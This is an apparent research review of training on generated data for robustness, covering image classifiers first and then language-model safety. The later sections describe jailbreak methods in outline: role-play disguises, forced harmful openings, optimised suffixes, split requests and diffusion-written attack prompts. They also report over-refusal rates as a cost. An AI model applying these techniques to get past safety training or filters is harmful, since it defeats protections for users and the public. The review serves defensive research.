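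The figure of about half is partly a result of the experiment's design, because exactly one of the two networks can agree with a person on each image. It is more informative that none of the four networks did clearly better than the others. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust networks that were not used to create the images. These agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The images are not slightly altered photographs, so the result does not contradict the human study on CIFAR-10. But it shows that a network can share some of people's mistakes on slightly altered photographs and still classify other images quite differently from people.

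### The exponential misalignment argument

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) looks for the cause of the remaining failures in that wider space of images. It defines a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all possible inputs that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. The manifold for cats includes photographs of cats, but also a vast number of images that look like random noise to people.

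To explore such a set, they start from random noise and adjust it step by step until the network is more than 90% confident that it shows a cat. They repeat this many times and measure in how many directions the resulting images vary. Their main measure is the participation ratio,

$$d=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2},$$

where each λ is the variance of the images along one direction. If all the variance lies along one direction, d is 1. If it is spread equally over all 3,072 directions, d is 3,072.

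The dimension d is about 10 for real CIFAR-10 photographs of one class, but about 3,060 for the inputs that an ordinary, non-robust WRN-28-10 assigns to one class. The set of inputs that this network classifies as cats therefore extends in almost every direction. Salvatore and colleagues argue that any photograph of a dog must lie very close to this set, so an attacker needs only a small perturbation to reach the wrong class. In a simplified model where the set is an ellipsoid, the average squared distance from a random image to the set falls from about 500 to about 50 as the set's dimension rises to the maximum. The researchers call the mismatch between the network's set and the real photographs exponential because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension.

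In a comparison of 18 networks from RobustBench, including the one with 73.71%, more robust networks had lower-dimensional sets. Even the most robust had a participation ratio of about 250, roughly 25 times that of real photographs. In a few of the lowest-dimensional classes, images that started as noise turned into recognisable horses, dogs or deer, but for most networks and classes they still looked like noise.

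On this view, generated images help because they bring the network's learned representation of a class closer to the real distribution. This fits the earlier finding that diffusion images help more than images from a poor GAN. But Salvatore and colleagues did not compare otherwise identical networks trained with and without generated images, so this explanation remains an interpretation.

The correlation across the 18 networks may also have other explanations. Robust networks are less confident, typically giving the correct class of a test photograph a probability of only 60% to 70%. A 90% threshold therefore selects unusually clear examples for them but ordinary ones for a non-robust network, which could make the robust networks' sets look smaller. The sampling method also contributes to the correlation. If a network becomes confident after a tiny change to the starting noise, the final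 images are still mostly noise and vary in nearly every direction. The method itself therefore produces part of the link between a short distance and a high measured dimension.

If the attack definition causes the last ten points of error, as Bartoldson and colleagues argue, no training method can remove them without making the network disagree with people. But if high-dimensional sets cause much of the error, as Salvatore and colleagues argue, a method that shrinks those sets should raise robust accuracy even with the same network size, number of images and FID. Both explanations could be true, since the best network is still far below the proposed ceiling. Salvatore and colleagues measured only networks that others had already trained. A direct test would penalize the dimension of these sets during adversarial training and measure whether robust accuracy rises above the formula's prediction.

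## Does the gain hold for larger images, other disturbances and proven guarantees?

Nearly all the results so far come from photographs of 32 by 32 pixels and from attacks of the kind used in training. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a thousand classes, the main gains reported from generated images in 2021 were below one point of robust accuracy. A newer generator has raised the gain to between three and five points. Generated images also improve certified robust accuracy considerably, but they help much less against ordinary disturbances such as fog and blur.

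### The first ImageNet results

ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs, which researchers usually crop or shrink to 224 by 224 pixels. Each image then contains 150,528 numbers, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) describes the usual test, which runs AutoAttack on 5,000 validation photographs with a budget of 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 budget.

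Sehwag and colleagues made the problem easier by shrinking the photographs and lowering the budget to 2/255. Gowal and colleagues kept the budget at 4/255 and added five million images from a diffusion model trained on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels. The table shows accuracy without and with generated images.

| Experiment | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sehwag and colleagues, 64 × 64 pixels, 2/255 | 54.8% → 55.1% | 28.1% → 28.4% |
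| Gowal and colleagues, ResNet-50, 200 epochs | 67.40% → 67.84% | 42.57% → 42.75% |
| Gowal and colleagues, ResNet-152, 100 epochs | 64.79% → 66.09% | 40.04% → 42.31% |
| Gowal and colleagues, ResNet-152, 200 epochs | 68.74% → 68.78% | 44.44% → 45.30% |

Generated images improved the ResNet-152 by 2.27 points after 100 epochs of training but only 0.86 after 200. Doubling the training time without generated images added 4.40 points, about five times as much as the images added to the longer run. The ImageNet networks could still learn more from their photographs, whereas on CIFAR-10 longer training made networks less robust without generated images and was worthwhile only with them.

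### Why were the gains so small?

One possible reason is that ImageNet already has about 25 times as many photographs as CIFAR-10, though its thousand classes have only about 1,300 each, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10. Larger images should also increase the need for data. In the two-class model of Schmidt and colleagues, the number of examples needed grows with the square root of the dimension. That square root is about 388 for ImageNet and 55 for CIFAR-10.

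The generated sets were also smaller relative to the real data than on CIFAR-10, since five million images are four times the size of ImageNet and a million are twenty times the size of CIFAR-10. DeepMind filled 80% of each batch with real photographs, so the generated images had little influence on training. On CIFAR-10, the best share of real images was 80% with blurry Gaussian samples, but 30% worked well with DDPM images. If DeepMind needed such a high share on ImageNet, its generator probably matched the real photographs less closely there.

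Gowal and colleagues suggest that the ResNet-50 gained almost nothing because its capacity is limited, which fits their theory that smaller networks need a more accurate generator. The ResNet-152, which has more than twice as many parameters, did gain more, but this is weak evidence for their explanation. The two gains differ by only 0.68 points, and the standard deviation between runs on CIFAR-10 was 0.39. Network size also made little difference to the gain from DDPM images on CIFAR-10.

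### Larger gains with a newer generator

Huang and colleagues provide a better test of generated images on ImageNet. They produced four million images of 256 by 256 pixels with LightningDiT, a recent diffusion model. They trained ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, for 100 epochs. Both classifiers started from DINOv3 networks, which had already been trained on a huge collection of unlabelled photographs.

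They also tested the feature-matching term from their CIFAR-10 experiments, which trains the classifier's internal features to be closer to the diffusion model's. The table gives robust accuracy at 4/255, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Training | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 49.40% (71.91%) | 51.62% (73.75%) |
| Photographs and feature matching | 51.77% (74.53%) | 52.95% (76.23%) |
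| Photographs and generated images | 54.34% (74.40%) | 54.88% (74.67%) |
| Photographs, generated images and feature matching | 56.42% (76.30%) | 55.53% (76.86%) |

Generated images alone added 4.94 points to the ConvNeXt-B and 3.26 to the ViT-B/16, several times the gains of 2021, from fewer images. The size of ImageNet therefore cannot be the main reason the earlier gains were so small. Through DINOv3, these classifiers had already benefited from far more real photographs than DeepMind's ResNets, yet they gained more from generated ones. That earlier learning did not involve attacks, so it may have done little to relieve the shortage of data for adversarial training.

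The better generator is the most likely cause of the larger gains, but the networks, starting points and training losses also differ. The closest controlled evidence comes from TinyImageNet, where replacing an older ImageNet diffusion model with EDM raised robust accuracy by 4.64 points. A direct test would be to train the same ImageNet classifier twice, once on images from the 2021 generator and once on the same number from LightningDiT.

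Feature matching helped both networks with or without generated images. For the ConvNeXt-B, the images alone added 4.94 points, feature matching alone added 2.37, and the two together added 7.02, nearly the sum of the separate gains. Feature matching helped less on the CIFAR datasets. With 20 million generated images, it raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 from 67.31% to 67.86% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, it raised the same architecture from 35.72% to 36.27% and a ViT-B/2 from 36.52% to 37.43%. Clean accuracy rose in every case, by 0.7 to 2.6 points across the three datasets. On ImageNet, feature matching lengthens training by about 13%.

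The features have to come from a diffusion model. When Huang and colleagues used features from DINOv3 or two other well-known pretrained networks as the target on ImageNet, training collapsed within a few epochs, even after they cut the weight of the extra term to a twelfth. DINOv3 is therefore a poor target during adversarial training, although it is a good starting point for a robust classifier. Huang and colleagues suspect that its features change too much when the input changes, whereas a diffusion model learns from noisy images and so has to recognise what they contain.

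### Scaling up on ImageNet

*Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher score of 71.54% under AutoAttack on ImageNet. When the researchers increased both the amount of generated data and the size of the network, the training loss began to swing up and down, which led to overfitting. They reached 71.54% after changing the training procedure to reduce this problem.

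This score of 71.54% is 15 points above the best result in the table, but the two may not be comparable because the study's abstract doesn't state the perturbation budget. The budget has a large effect on the score. The best ConvNeXt-B of Huang and colleagues scores 56.42% at 4/255 and 67.48% at 2/255. The abstract credits both generated data and larger networks, but we can't tell how much each contributed from a single score for the whole method.

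Enough real photographs can also greatly improve robustness on ImageNet. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports adversarially training a very large vision transformer on DataComp-1B, a collection of more than a billion captioned images from the web. The model beat the previous ImageNet robustness record under the ℓ∞ norm by 11.4 points. Where such collections exist, generated images have to outperform additional photographs as well as the original training set.

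### Attacks that the network has not trained against

A network trained against one kind of perturbation may be vulnerable to another. Huang and colleagues took CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ∞ perturbations and attacked them with ℓ2 perturbations, using the usual limit of 0.5.

| Network, trained at ℓ∞ 8/255 | Generated images | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
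| WRN-34-10 | none | 55.27% | 62.28% |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 63.35% | 66.70% |
| WRN-28-10 with feature matching | 1 million | 64.09% | 69.19% |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 67.31% | 70.25% |
| WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 70.69% | 69.78% |

Some of the gain carries over to the new attack. But the WRN-70-16 is slightly worse under the ℓ2 norm than the much smaller WRN-28-10 above it, even though it leads by more than three points under the ℓ∞ norm. A WRN-70-16 trained against ℓ2 attacks with the same number of generated images reaches 84.86%, so generated images do not replace training against the attack used in the test. Feature matching added 2.49 points against the new attack and 0.74 against the one used in training.

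The ImageNet results are mixed. Under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 2, generated images raised the robust accuracy of the ConvNeXt-B from 40.01% to 43.54% but lowered that of the ViT-B/16 from 53.26% to 50.75%. The ViT-B/16 had become more robust to the ℓ∞ attacks it trained against, so testing only those attacks would not have revealed the loss. Adding feature matching raised its robust accuracy under the ℓ2 attack to 55.81%, higher than without generated images.

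### Certified robust accuracy

All of these scores could fall if somebody invents a stronger attack. Randomized smoothing, which takes the most frequent answer over many noisy copies of an image, avoids this. Suppose the noise added to each value has standard deviation σ and the winning class receives a share p of the answers, where p is more than half. No perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

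can then change the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and p = 96%, R is 0.44. With p = 95%, it is 0.41. A program can only estimate p from a sample of noisy copies, so it uses a cautious lower estimate, and the guarantee holds with very high probability.

Sehwag and colleagues certified CIFAR-10 networks at an ℓ2 budget of 110/255, or 0.43, which they chose because it corresponds to an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. Changing all 3,072 values in an image by 2 levels gives an ℓ2 length of 2 × √3,072, or about 111 levels.

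They trained for these certificates without attacks, using a loss like that of TRADES but replacing the attacked images with copies that had random noise added. They added 10 million DDPM images and compared the results with those of Carmon and colleagues, who had used the same kind of loss.

| Method | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | none | 77.9% | 58.6% |
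| Carmon and colleagues | 500,000 photographs | 80.7% | 63.8% |
| Sehwag and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 10 million generated | 79.4% | 64.6% |
| Sehwag and colleagues, WRN-28-10 | 10 million generated | 80.4% | 66.2% |

Generated images raised certified robust accuracy by 7.6 points and beat the extra photographs by 2.4 points, although there were twenty times as many generated images as extra photographs. Even the small ResNet-18 trained with generated images did better than the network trained with extra photographs. This training uses only random noise, not adversarial attacks, so generated images must do more than help a network resist the particular attacks used in adversarial training. Because the accuracy is certified, a stronger attack developed later cannot undo the gain.

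Later work applied the idea to deterministic certificates, which need no random noise. Many of these methods limit how fast the network's output can change with its input, so no small perturbation can change the prediction if the correct class leads by a wide margin. Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, used diffusion images to raise the best deterministic results on CIFAR-10 by 3.95 points at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255 and by 1.39 points at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They found that the images help most when a network does much better on its training images than on test images, which fits the view that generated data mainly reduces the generalization penalty.

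Networks with such strict limits often struggle to fit even their training images, so they also need more capacity. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2024) combined filtered generated images with larger final layers and improved the best deterministic results by up to 8.5 points. That figure combines the effects of the new architecture and the data.

Proven robust accuracy is still far below the accuracy measured under attack. At an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, Huang and colleagues' best ViT-B/2 classifies 91.74% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under AutoAttack, while the WRN-28-10 in the table has a certified accuracy of 66.2% at the equivalent ℓ2 budget. They are different networks from different years, but a gap of 25 points is too large for age alone to explain. The 91.74% result casts further doubt on Zhang and Sun's estimate of a 67.49% ceiling at this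 budget.

A diffusion model can also act as the classifier. A program adds noise to the input, has the model remove it once for each possible class, and picks the class whose result is closest to the original. This method also gives certificates when combined with randomized smoothing. But the computation required grows with the number of classes, and Huang and colleagues consider the method impractical for a full test on ImageNet.

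### Fog, blur and other common corruptions

Most disturbances outside the laboratory are not deliberate attacks. Fog, motion blur or a noisy camera sensor can change an image by far more than 8 brightness levels, but the change isn't chosen to fool a particular network. Researchers measure corruption robustness as the average accuracy over a fixed set of such disturbances, using corrupted test sets such as CIFAR-100-C.

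Replacing photographs with generated images has mixed effects on networks trained without attacks. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training* (2024) reports that this can improve their recognition of sketches and artistic renditions of the ImageNet classes. But *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) reports that such networks are significantly more vulnerable to adversarial examples when trained on generated images than when trained on photographs, and that a mixture of the two gives the best robustness.

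The most detailed study of common corruptions is by Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*. They used the EDM images that Wang and colleagues had released and repainted some of them in the style of a randomly chosen painting. The method, called style transfer, converts the image c and the painting s into features and calculates

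$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(c,s)=\sigma(s)\,\frac{c-\mu(c)}{\sigma(c)}+\mu(s),$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each feature across the picture. A second network turns the result back into an image. A frog keeps its shape but takes on the colours and textures of the painting. Siedel and colleagues expected this to help because generated shapes are usually good while generated textures often look slightly wrong.

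They trained a WRN-28-4 with every combination of generated images, style transfer and TrivialAugment, which applies one random edit, such as a rotation or colour change, to each image. The table gives accuracy on corrupted test images, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Added to ordinary training | CIFAR-100-C | TinyImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.84% (77.43%) | 24.61% (61.95%) |
| Generated images | 51.96% (80.26%) | 33.74% (73.37%) |
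| Style transfer | 62.27% (78.94%) | 34.82% (64.21%) |
| TrivialAugment | 65.87% (81.85%) | 39.4% (67.99%) |
| Style transfer and TrivialAugment | 70.1% (82.09%) | 44.41% (68.1%) |
| All three | 71.56% (82.4%) | 48.0% (73.07%) |

On CIFAR-100, generated images alone raised accuracy by about three points on both corrupted and clean images, so they seem to have improved the classifier in general without making it especially resistant to corruption. Style transfer raised accuracy by 13.4 points on corrupted images but only 1.5 on clean ones. Adding generated images to style transfer and TrivialAugment raised accuracy by just 1.46 points. The larger gains on TinyImageNet partly reflect extra photographs, because the generator for that dataset was trained on all of ImageNet.

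With longer training and a few more augmentations, the combined method reached 93.54% on CIFAR-10-C and 74.9% on CIFAR-100-C. NoisyMix, the previous leading method, reached 92.8% and 72.78% with equally long training. Siedel and colleagues report the best of three runs, so the lead of less than one point on CIFAR-10-C is not firm evidence of an improvement.

Their results show another limit of FID. Repainting replaces the means and standard deviations of an image's features, and FID compares similar statistics, so it rises sharply. On CIFAR-100, the classifier did best with 40% to 50% of the generated images repainted, which raised FID from 3.32 to between 9.55 and 13.06. Wang and colleagues had found that a lower FID meant a more robust classifier when they changed only the number of denoising steps, but that rule doesn't hold for deliberate, useful changes such as repainting.

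Siedel and colleagues also point out that the way they chose the share of generated data favours too high a share. They compared shares on photographs held back from the classifier's training, but the diffusion model had learned from those photographs, so its images resemble them more closely than they resemble new photographs. To avoid this bias, researchers would have to hold the photographs back from the diffusion model's training as well.

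## How is generated data used to train language models to resist harmful requests?

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict ordinary text, then use example answers and feedback to make it helpful and teach it to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to do what this safety training taught it to refuse. According to *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), attackers usually disguise the request with something like a role-play or a hypothetical scenario, which changes the wording but not the harmful intent.

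Researchers report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack produces a harmful answer. They also measure how often the model refuses harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless.

Developers use generated text to train the language model or to train separate filters that monitor its conversations. Some researchers also sample prompts from a generative model and run adversarial training on them, which is the method most similar to adversarially training image classifiers on generated images.

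### Refusals that are only a few words deep

The Princeton group behind one of the 2021 image papers has moved to language models. Prateek Mittal, a co-author of that paper, helped show in 2023 that adversarial images can jailbreak language models that accept images. Another 2023 paper from the group showed that fine-tuning, a short round of further training, can undo a model's safety training even when the new data is harmless.

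Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that many such weaknesses arise because safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. They gave 330 harmful instructions to a version of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, that had not had safety training. It gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them, but to only 2.1% when the team forced every answer to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". A model can therefore appear safe after learning little more than how to start a refusal.

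The safety-trained version seems to have learned much the same thing, since 96.1% of its answers to these instructions began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues also found that the two versions' token-by-token predictions for a harmful answer differed greatly at the first few tokens and much less after that.

The probability π of a harmful answer h to an instruction x shows why this is fragile:

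$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\times\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

The probability that a model gives a particular harmful answer is the probability of the answer's first token times the probability of the rest given that token. If training lowers the first factor to zero and leaves the second at one, the product is zero and the model passes its safety tests. But if an attacker gets the first token in place, the model will complete the answer.

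Ordinary training data does little to teach a model to stop once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example answers do not naturally begin a harmful one and then refuse halfway through. When a model is trained on feedback, the scores apply to answers it wrote itself. Once these nearly always begin with a refusal, the model is hardly ever penalised for what it would write after a harmful opening.

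### Training a model to recover

Qi and colleagues therefore constructed the missing examples. Each one combines a harmful instruction x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. The training text contains the instruction and the first k tokens of the harmful answer, then switches to the refusal, often mid-sentence.

They made 256 such examples. Most of the instructions came from an earlier collection by red teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. The safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote the refusals, and a copy the team had jailbroken by fine-tuning wrote the harmful answers. Nobody had to label the passages, because the source of each one determined whether the model being trained should learn to produce it.

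The team then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on this loss:

$$\min_\theta\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\big]$$

The first term makes the refusal more likely after k harmful tokens. In half the cases k is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and in the other half it is a random number from 1 to 100. The second term uses harmless instructions x′ with the original model's answers y′, so that the model keeps its normal behaviour. Training used an α of 0.2 and 16 harmful examples per batch, and took about 160 updates.

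The table gives attack success rates before and after this training. The optimised suffix is a string that a program searches for and adds to the request. The sampling attack varies the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Forced opening of 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Forced opening of 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
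| Optimised suffix, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The forced openings are the easiest test, because the training examples imitate them at lengths of up to 100 tokens. The drop in the sampling attack's success rate is stronger evidence of robustness, because the training contained no examples of that attack. Optimised suffixes still worked on almost a fifth of the requests, and fine-tuning on harmful examples could still remove the model's resistance.

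Helpfulness fell only slightly. On AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, the share of answers that beat a reference model's fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The test does not focus on harmless requests that sound dangerous, where a model trained to refuse is most likely to make mistakes.

Llama-2 is old, but newer work still finds shallow safety training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared ordinary training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers with a staged version. Across three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total. The effect also lasted further into the response, where average suppression between tokens 20 and 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0.

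A model's internal state may also indicate that an answer is harmful even as the model continues writing it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of harmful answers, and read the model's internal state at that point. This state distinguished harmful from harmless answers more clearly as the answers grew longer, while the state at the answer's ordinary tokens distinguished them much less clearly.

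Training targets can also come from the model itself. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* pairs 100 harmful requests with jailbreak versions of them. The model normally refuses the plain request, and training teaches it to give the same refusal to the jailbreak version.

### Model-written reasoning about safety rules

A model trained on refusals has to infer the rules from examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the model the rules directly. OpenAI used it for its o-series reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

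The method starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful but given no safety training. For each prompt, a program adds the relevant safety rules to the model's instructions. The model writes a chain of thought that refers to those rules, and then an answer. A separate reward model, also given the rules, scores the answers and filters out the poor examples.

The program then deletes the rules from the instructions and trains the model on the remaining prompt, chain of thought and answer. The model can no longer copy the rules from its input, so it has to learn to recall them. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the model answers more prompts and the reward model scores its answers. People write the rules but don't have to write or label the chains of thought.

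OpenAI reports that its o1 model resisted jailbreaks in the public StrongREJECT test better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It also did better on XSTest, which consists largely of harmless requests that sound dangerous. But o1 differed from those models in much more than its safety training, so the comparison cannot show how much the generated reasoning contributed.

*STAR-1* (2025) compares open reasoning models before and after fine-tuning on just 1,000 safety examples. The prompts come from public safety datasets, a model writes reasoning based on safety policies, and a GPT-4o-based scoring system selects the best examples. Fine-tuning improved safety by an average of 40% across four benchmarks and lowered reasoning ability by an average of 1.1% across five tasks.

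OpenAI has since changed what this kind of training rewards. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) found that the older o3 model judged requests too much by their apparent intent. It answered a dangerous technical question in full when the wording was neutral, but refused to give the same information when the wording was slightly more suspicious.

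For GPT-5, the team kept the method of generating reasoning from written rules but allowed three kinds of answer. The model can answer fully, give only general information, or refuse and suggest a safe alternative. During reinforcement learning, the reward for an answer is

$$r=h\times s,$$

where h is a score for helpfulness and s a score for safety, both between 0 and 1. A detailed answer that seriously breaks the rules has s = 0 and earns nothing. A safe but curt refusal with h = 0.1 earns 0.1, while a safe answer that offers a useful alternative, with h = 0.6, earns 0.6. The model therefore has a reason to look for the most helpful answer that the rules allow.

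Yuan and colleagues tested this with two models that differed only in the type of safety training they received. They used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users and four answers per prompt. The new training made answers safer when the user's intent was unclear, and left safety about the same when the intent was plainly harmless or malicious. Among safe answers to malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of that rise comes from the scale, which gives 1 point to a bare refusal and 2 points to a refusal with safety advice.

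### Filters trained on generated conversations

A developer can also leave the language model as it is and add a classifier that blocks harmful conversations. Anthropic chose this approach after finding that fine-tuning a model on successful attacks in one setting, such as ordinary text, did not reliably protect it in another, such as computer code. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers trained mainly on generated text. They are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a dangerous field such as chemical weapons.

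The process starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the permitted list includes high-school chemistry and the forbidden list includes purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes questions for each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Each example gets its label from the constitution category it was written for, so no one has to label it by hand. Another model removes examples in which the first model mistakenly refused.

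The team then varied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, and applying known jailbreak techniques. They also had a model invent new attacks from descriptions of old ones. To reduce false alarms, they added many harmless conversations.

Two filters were trained on this data. One reads the user's prompt. The other reads the answer as the model writes it and predicts after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful, so it can stop the model partway through the answer.

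Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to break it, with rewards of up to $15,000. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. To succeed completely, a jailbreak had to get answers to ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model gives. None of the 113 reports met this standard. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai service, which made it unusable in practice.

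An improved version was much more selective. The team tested it on 5,681 jailbreak attempts built with techniques left out of the training data. The filters cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to less than 5%. They also raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations in the sample, and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. Refusals rose more on harmless chemistry questions. The team set the filters' thresholds using its jailbreak dataset, so the measured success rate may be slightly too low.

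At a fixed rate of false alarms, filters caught more attacks when they were trained on more generated data, and generally also when the team varied that data in more ways. Larger filters also caught more. Removing the permitted categories from the constitution made the filters less robust, probably because a filter that cannot recognise harmless chemistry needs a higher threshold for blocking to let it through.

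### Reading the question and the answer together

In later tests, Anthropic found two weaknesses in these filters. Attackers could split a harmful request into several innocent-looking pieces, or get the model to answer in a disguised form that made sense only alongside the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the two filters with one that evaluates the answer together with the question. They still trained it on data generated from a constitution.

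Running a large filter on every exchange takes a lot of computation, so the team added a first check that uses much less and passes only suspicious exchanges to the larger filter. A false alarm at the first check uses a little more computation but does not lead to a refusal, so this check can be oversensitive.

In the final system, the first check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the protected model has already computed while writing its answer. If ψₜ stands for those numbers at token t, the probe's estimate that the exchange is harmful is

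$$p_t=\sigma(W^\top\psi_t+b),$$

where W and b are learned and σ turns the result into a probability. This needs thousands of times less computation than even a small separate language model.

The labels are difficult to train on because each one applies to a whole exchange, while the probe has to score every token. If a harmful and a harmless conversation begin with the same harmless sentences, ordinary training would push the probe's score for that opening towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues instead averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens and gave most weight in the loss to the places where the score for harm was highest. The probe's score can then stay low during the opening and rise when the harmful part appears.

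Training the probe on more than about a quarter of the exchanges did not improve it. It learned about equally well from the labels from the generation process and from the predictions of a larger trained filter.

The table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals on ordinary traffic |
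|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompt and answer | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then large filter | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and filter together | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

There is much stronger evidence that cost fell than that vulnerabilities did. At the rate in the first row, 198,000 attempts would yield 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but would yield one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the rewards for attackers changed between tests.

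Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of red teaming. But expert attackers outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the system in the third row, though this took considerable effort and automated tools.

### Prompts from a diffusion language model

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026), from the Technical University of Munich, presents the method closest to the image experiments. It starts from the problem that an adversarially trained model may resist a computer-optimised attack but still answer the same harmful request when somebody translates it or puts it in the past tense.

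Hu and colleagues argue that adversarial training leaves language models vulnerable because the training set is too narrow. The training searches hard for the worst change to each prompt in the set, but those prompts cover only a small part of the ways people might make a harmful request. They call this difference a distribution gap, and cite the theorem by Schmidt and colleagues that robust learning can need many more examples than standard learning. Hu and colleagues' method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), fills the gap with generated prompts.

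An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it can't easily write a prompt to fit a given answer. A diffusion language model can, because it fills in blanks over many steps, in any order. If a program fixes the answer and leaves the prompt blank, the model writes prompts that could plausibly have led to that answer.

The researchers took 100 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, a public collection, each paired with the opening of a compliant answer. The diffusion model LLaDA wrote 1,000 prompts for each behaviour. The researchers tried every prompt on the model they wanted to protect, had another model score the answers for harm, and kept the 16 most effective prompts for each behaviour, 1,600 in total.

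They then ran adversarial training on these prompts. The attack does not change the words. It changes the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words inside the model. For a prompt x with perturbation δ, the loss is

$$L_{\text{adv}}=\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(y_{\text{refusal}}\mid x+\delta),$$

where y is the harmful answer. The attack raises this loss by making the harmful answer more likely and the refusal less likely, and training lowers it again. Instead of a small perturbation budget, the team limited the attack to 20 or 40 steps. A further term penalises changes in the model's behaviour on ordinary conversations.

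### How much did the generated prompts add?

The main test used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, another public collection. The last column of the table gives the score on XSTest, and the other columns give attack success rates, where lower is better. "Embedding attacks only" is the same adversarial training without the generated prompts. MixAT is an earlier method that adds optimised text attacks. "Generated prompts only" leaves out the embedding attacks.

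| Model and training | Optimised suffix | Attacks written by another model | Random changes to the text | Diffusion-generated prompts | Any attack | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, original | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Embedding attacks only | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Generated prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
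| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 92% | 45% | 98% | 99% | 100% | 74.8% |
| Embedding attacks only | 9% | 14% | 11% | 92% | 93% | 54.4% |
| MixAT | 5% | 2% | 0% | 75% | 75% | 38.8% |
| DAT | 5% | 0% | 2% | 14% | 18% | 46.4% |

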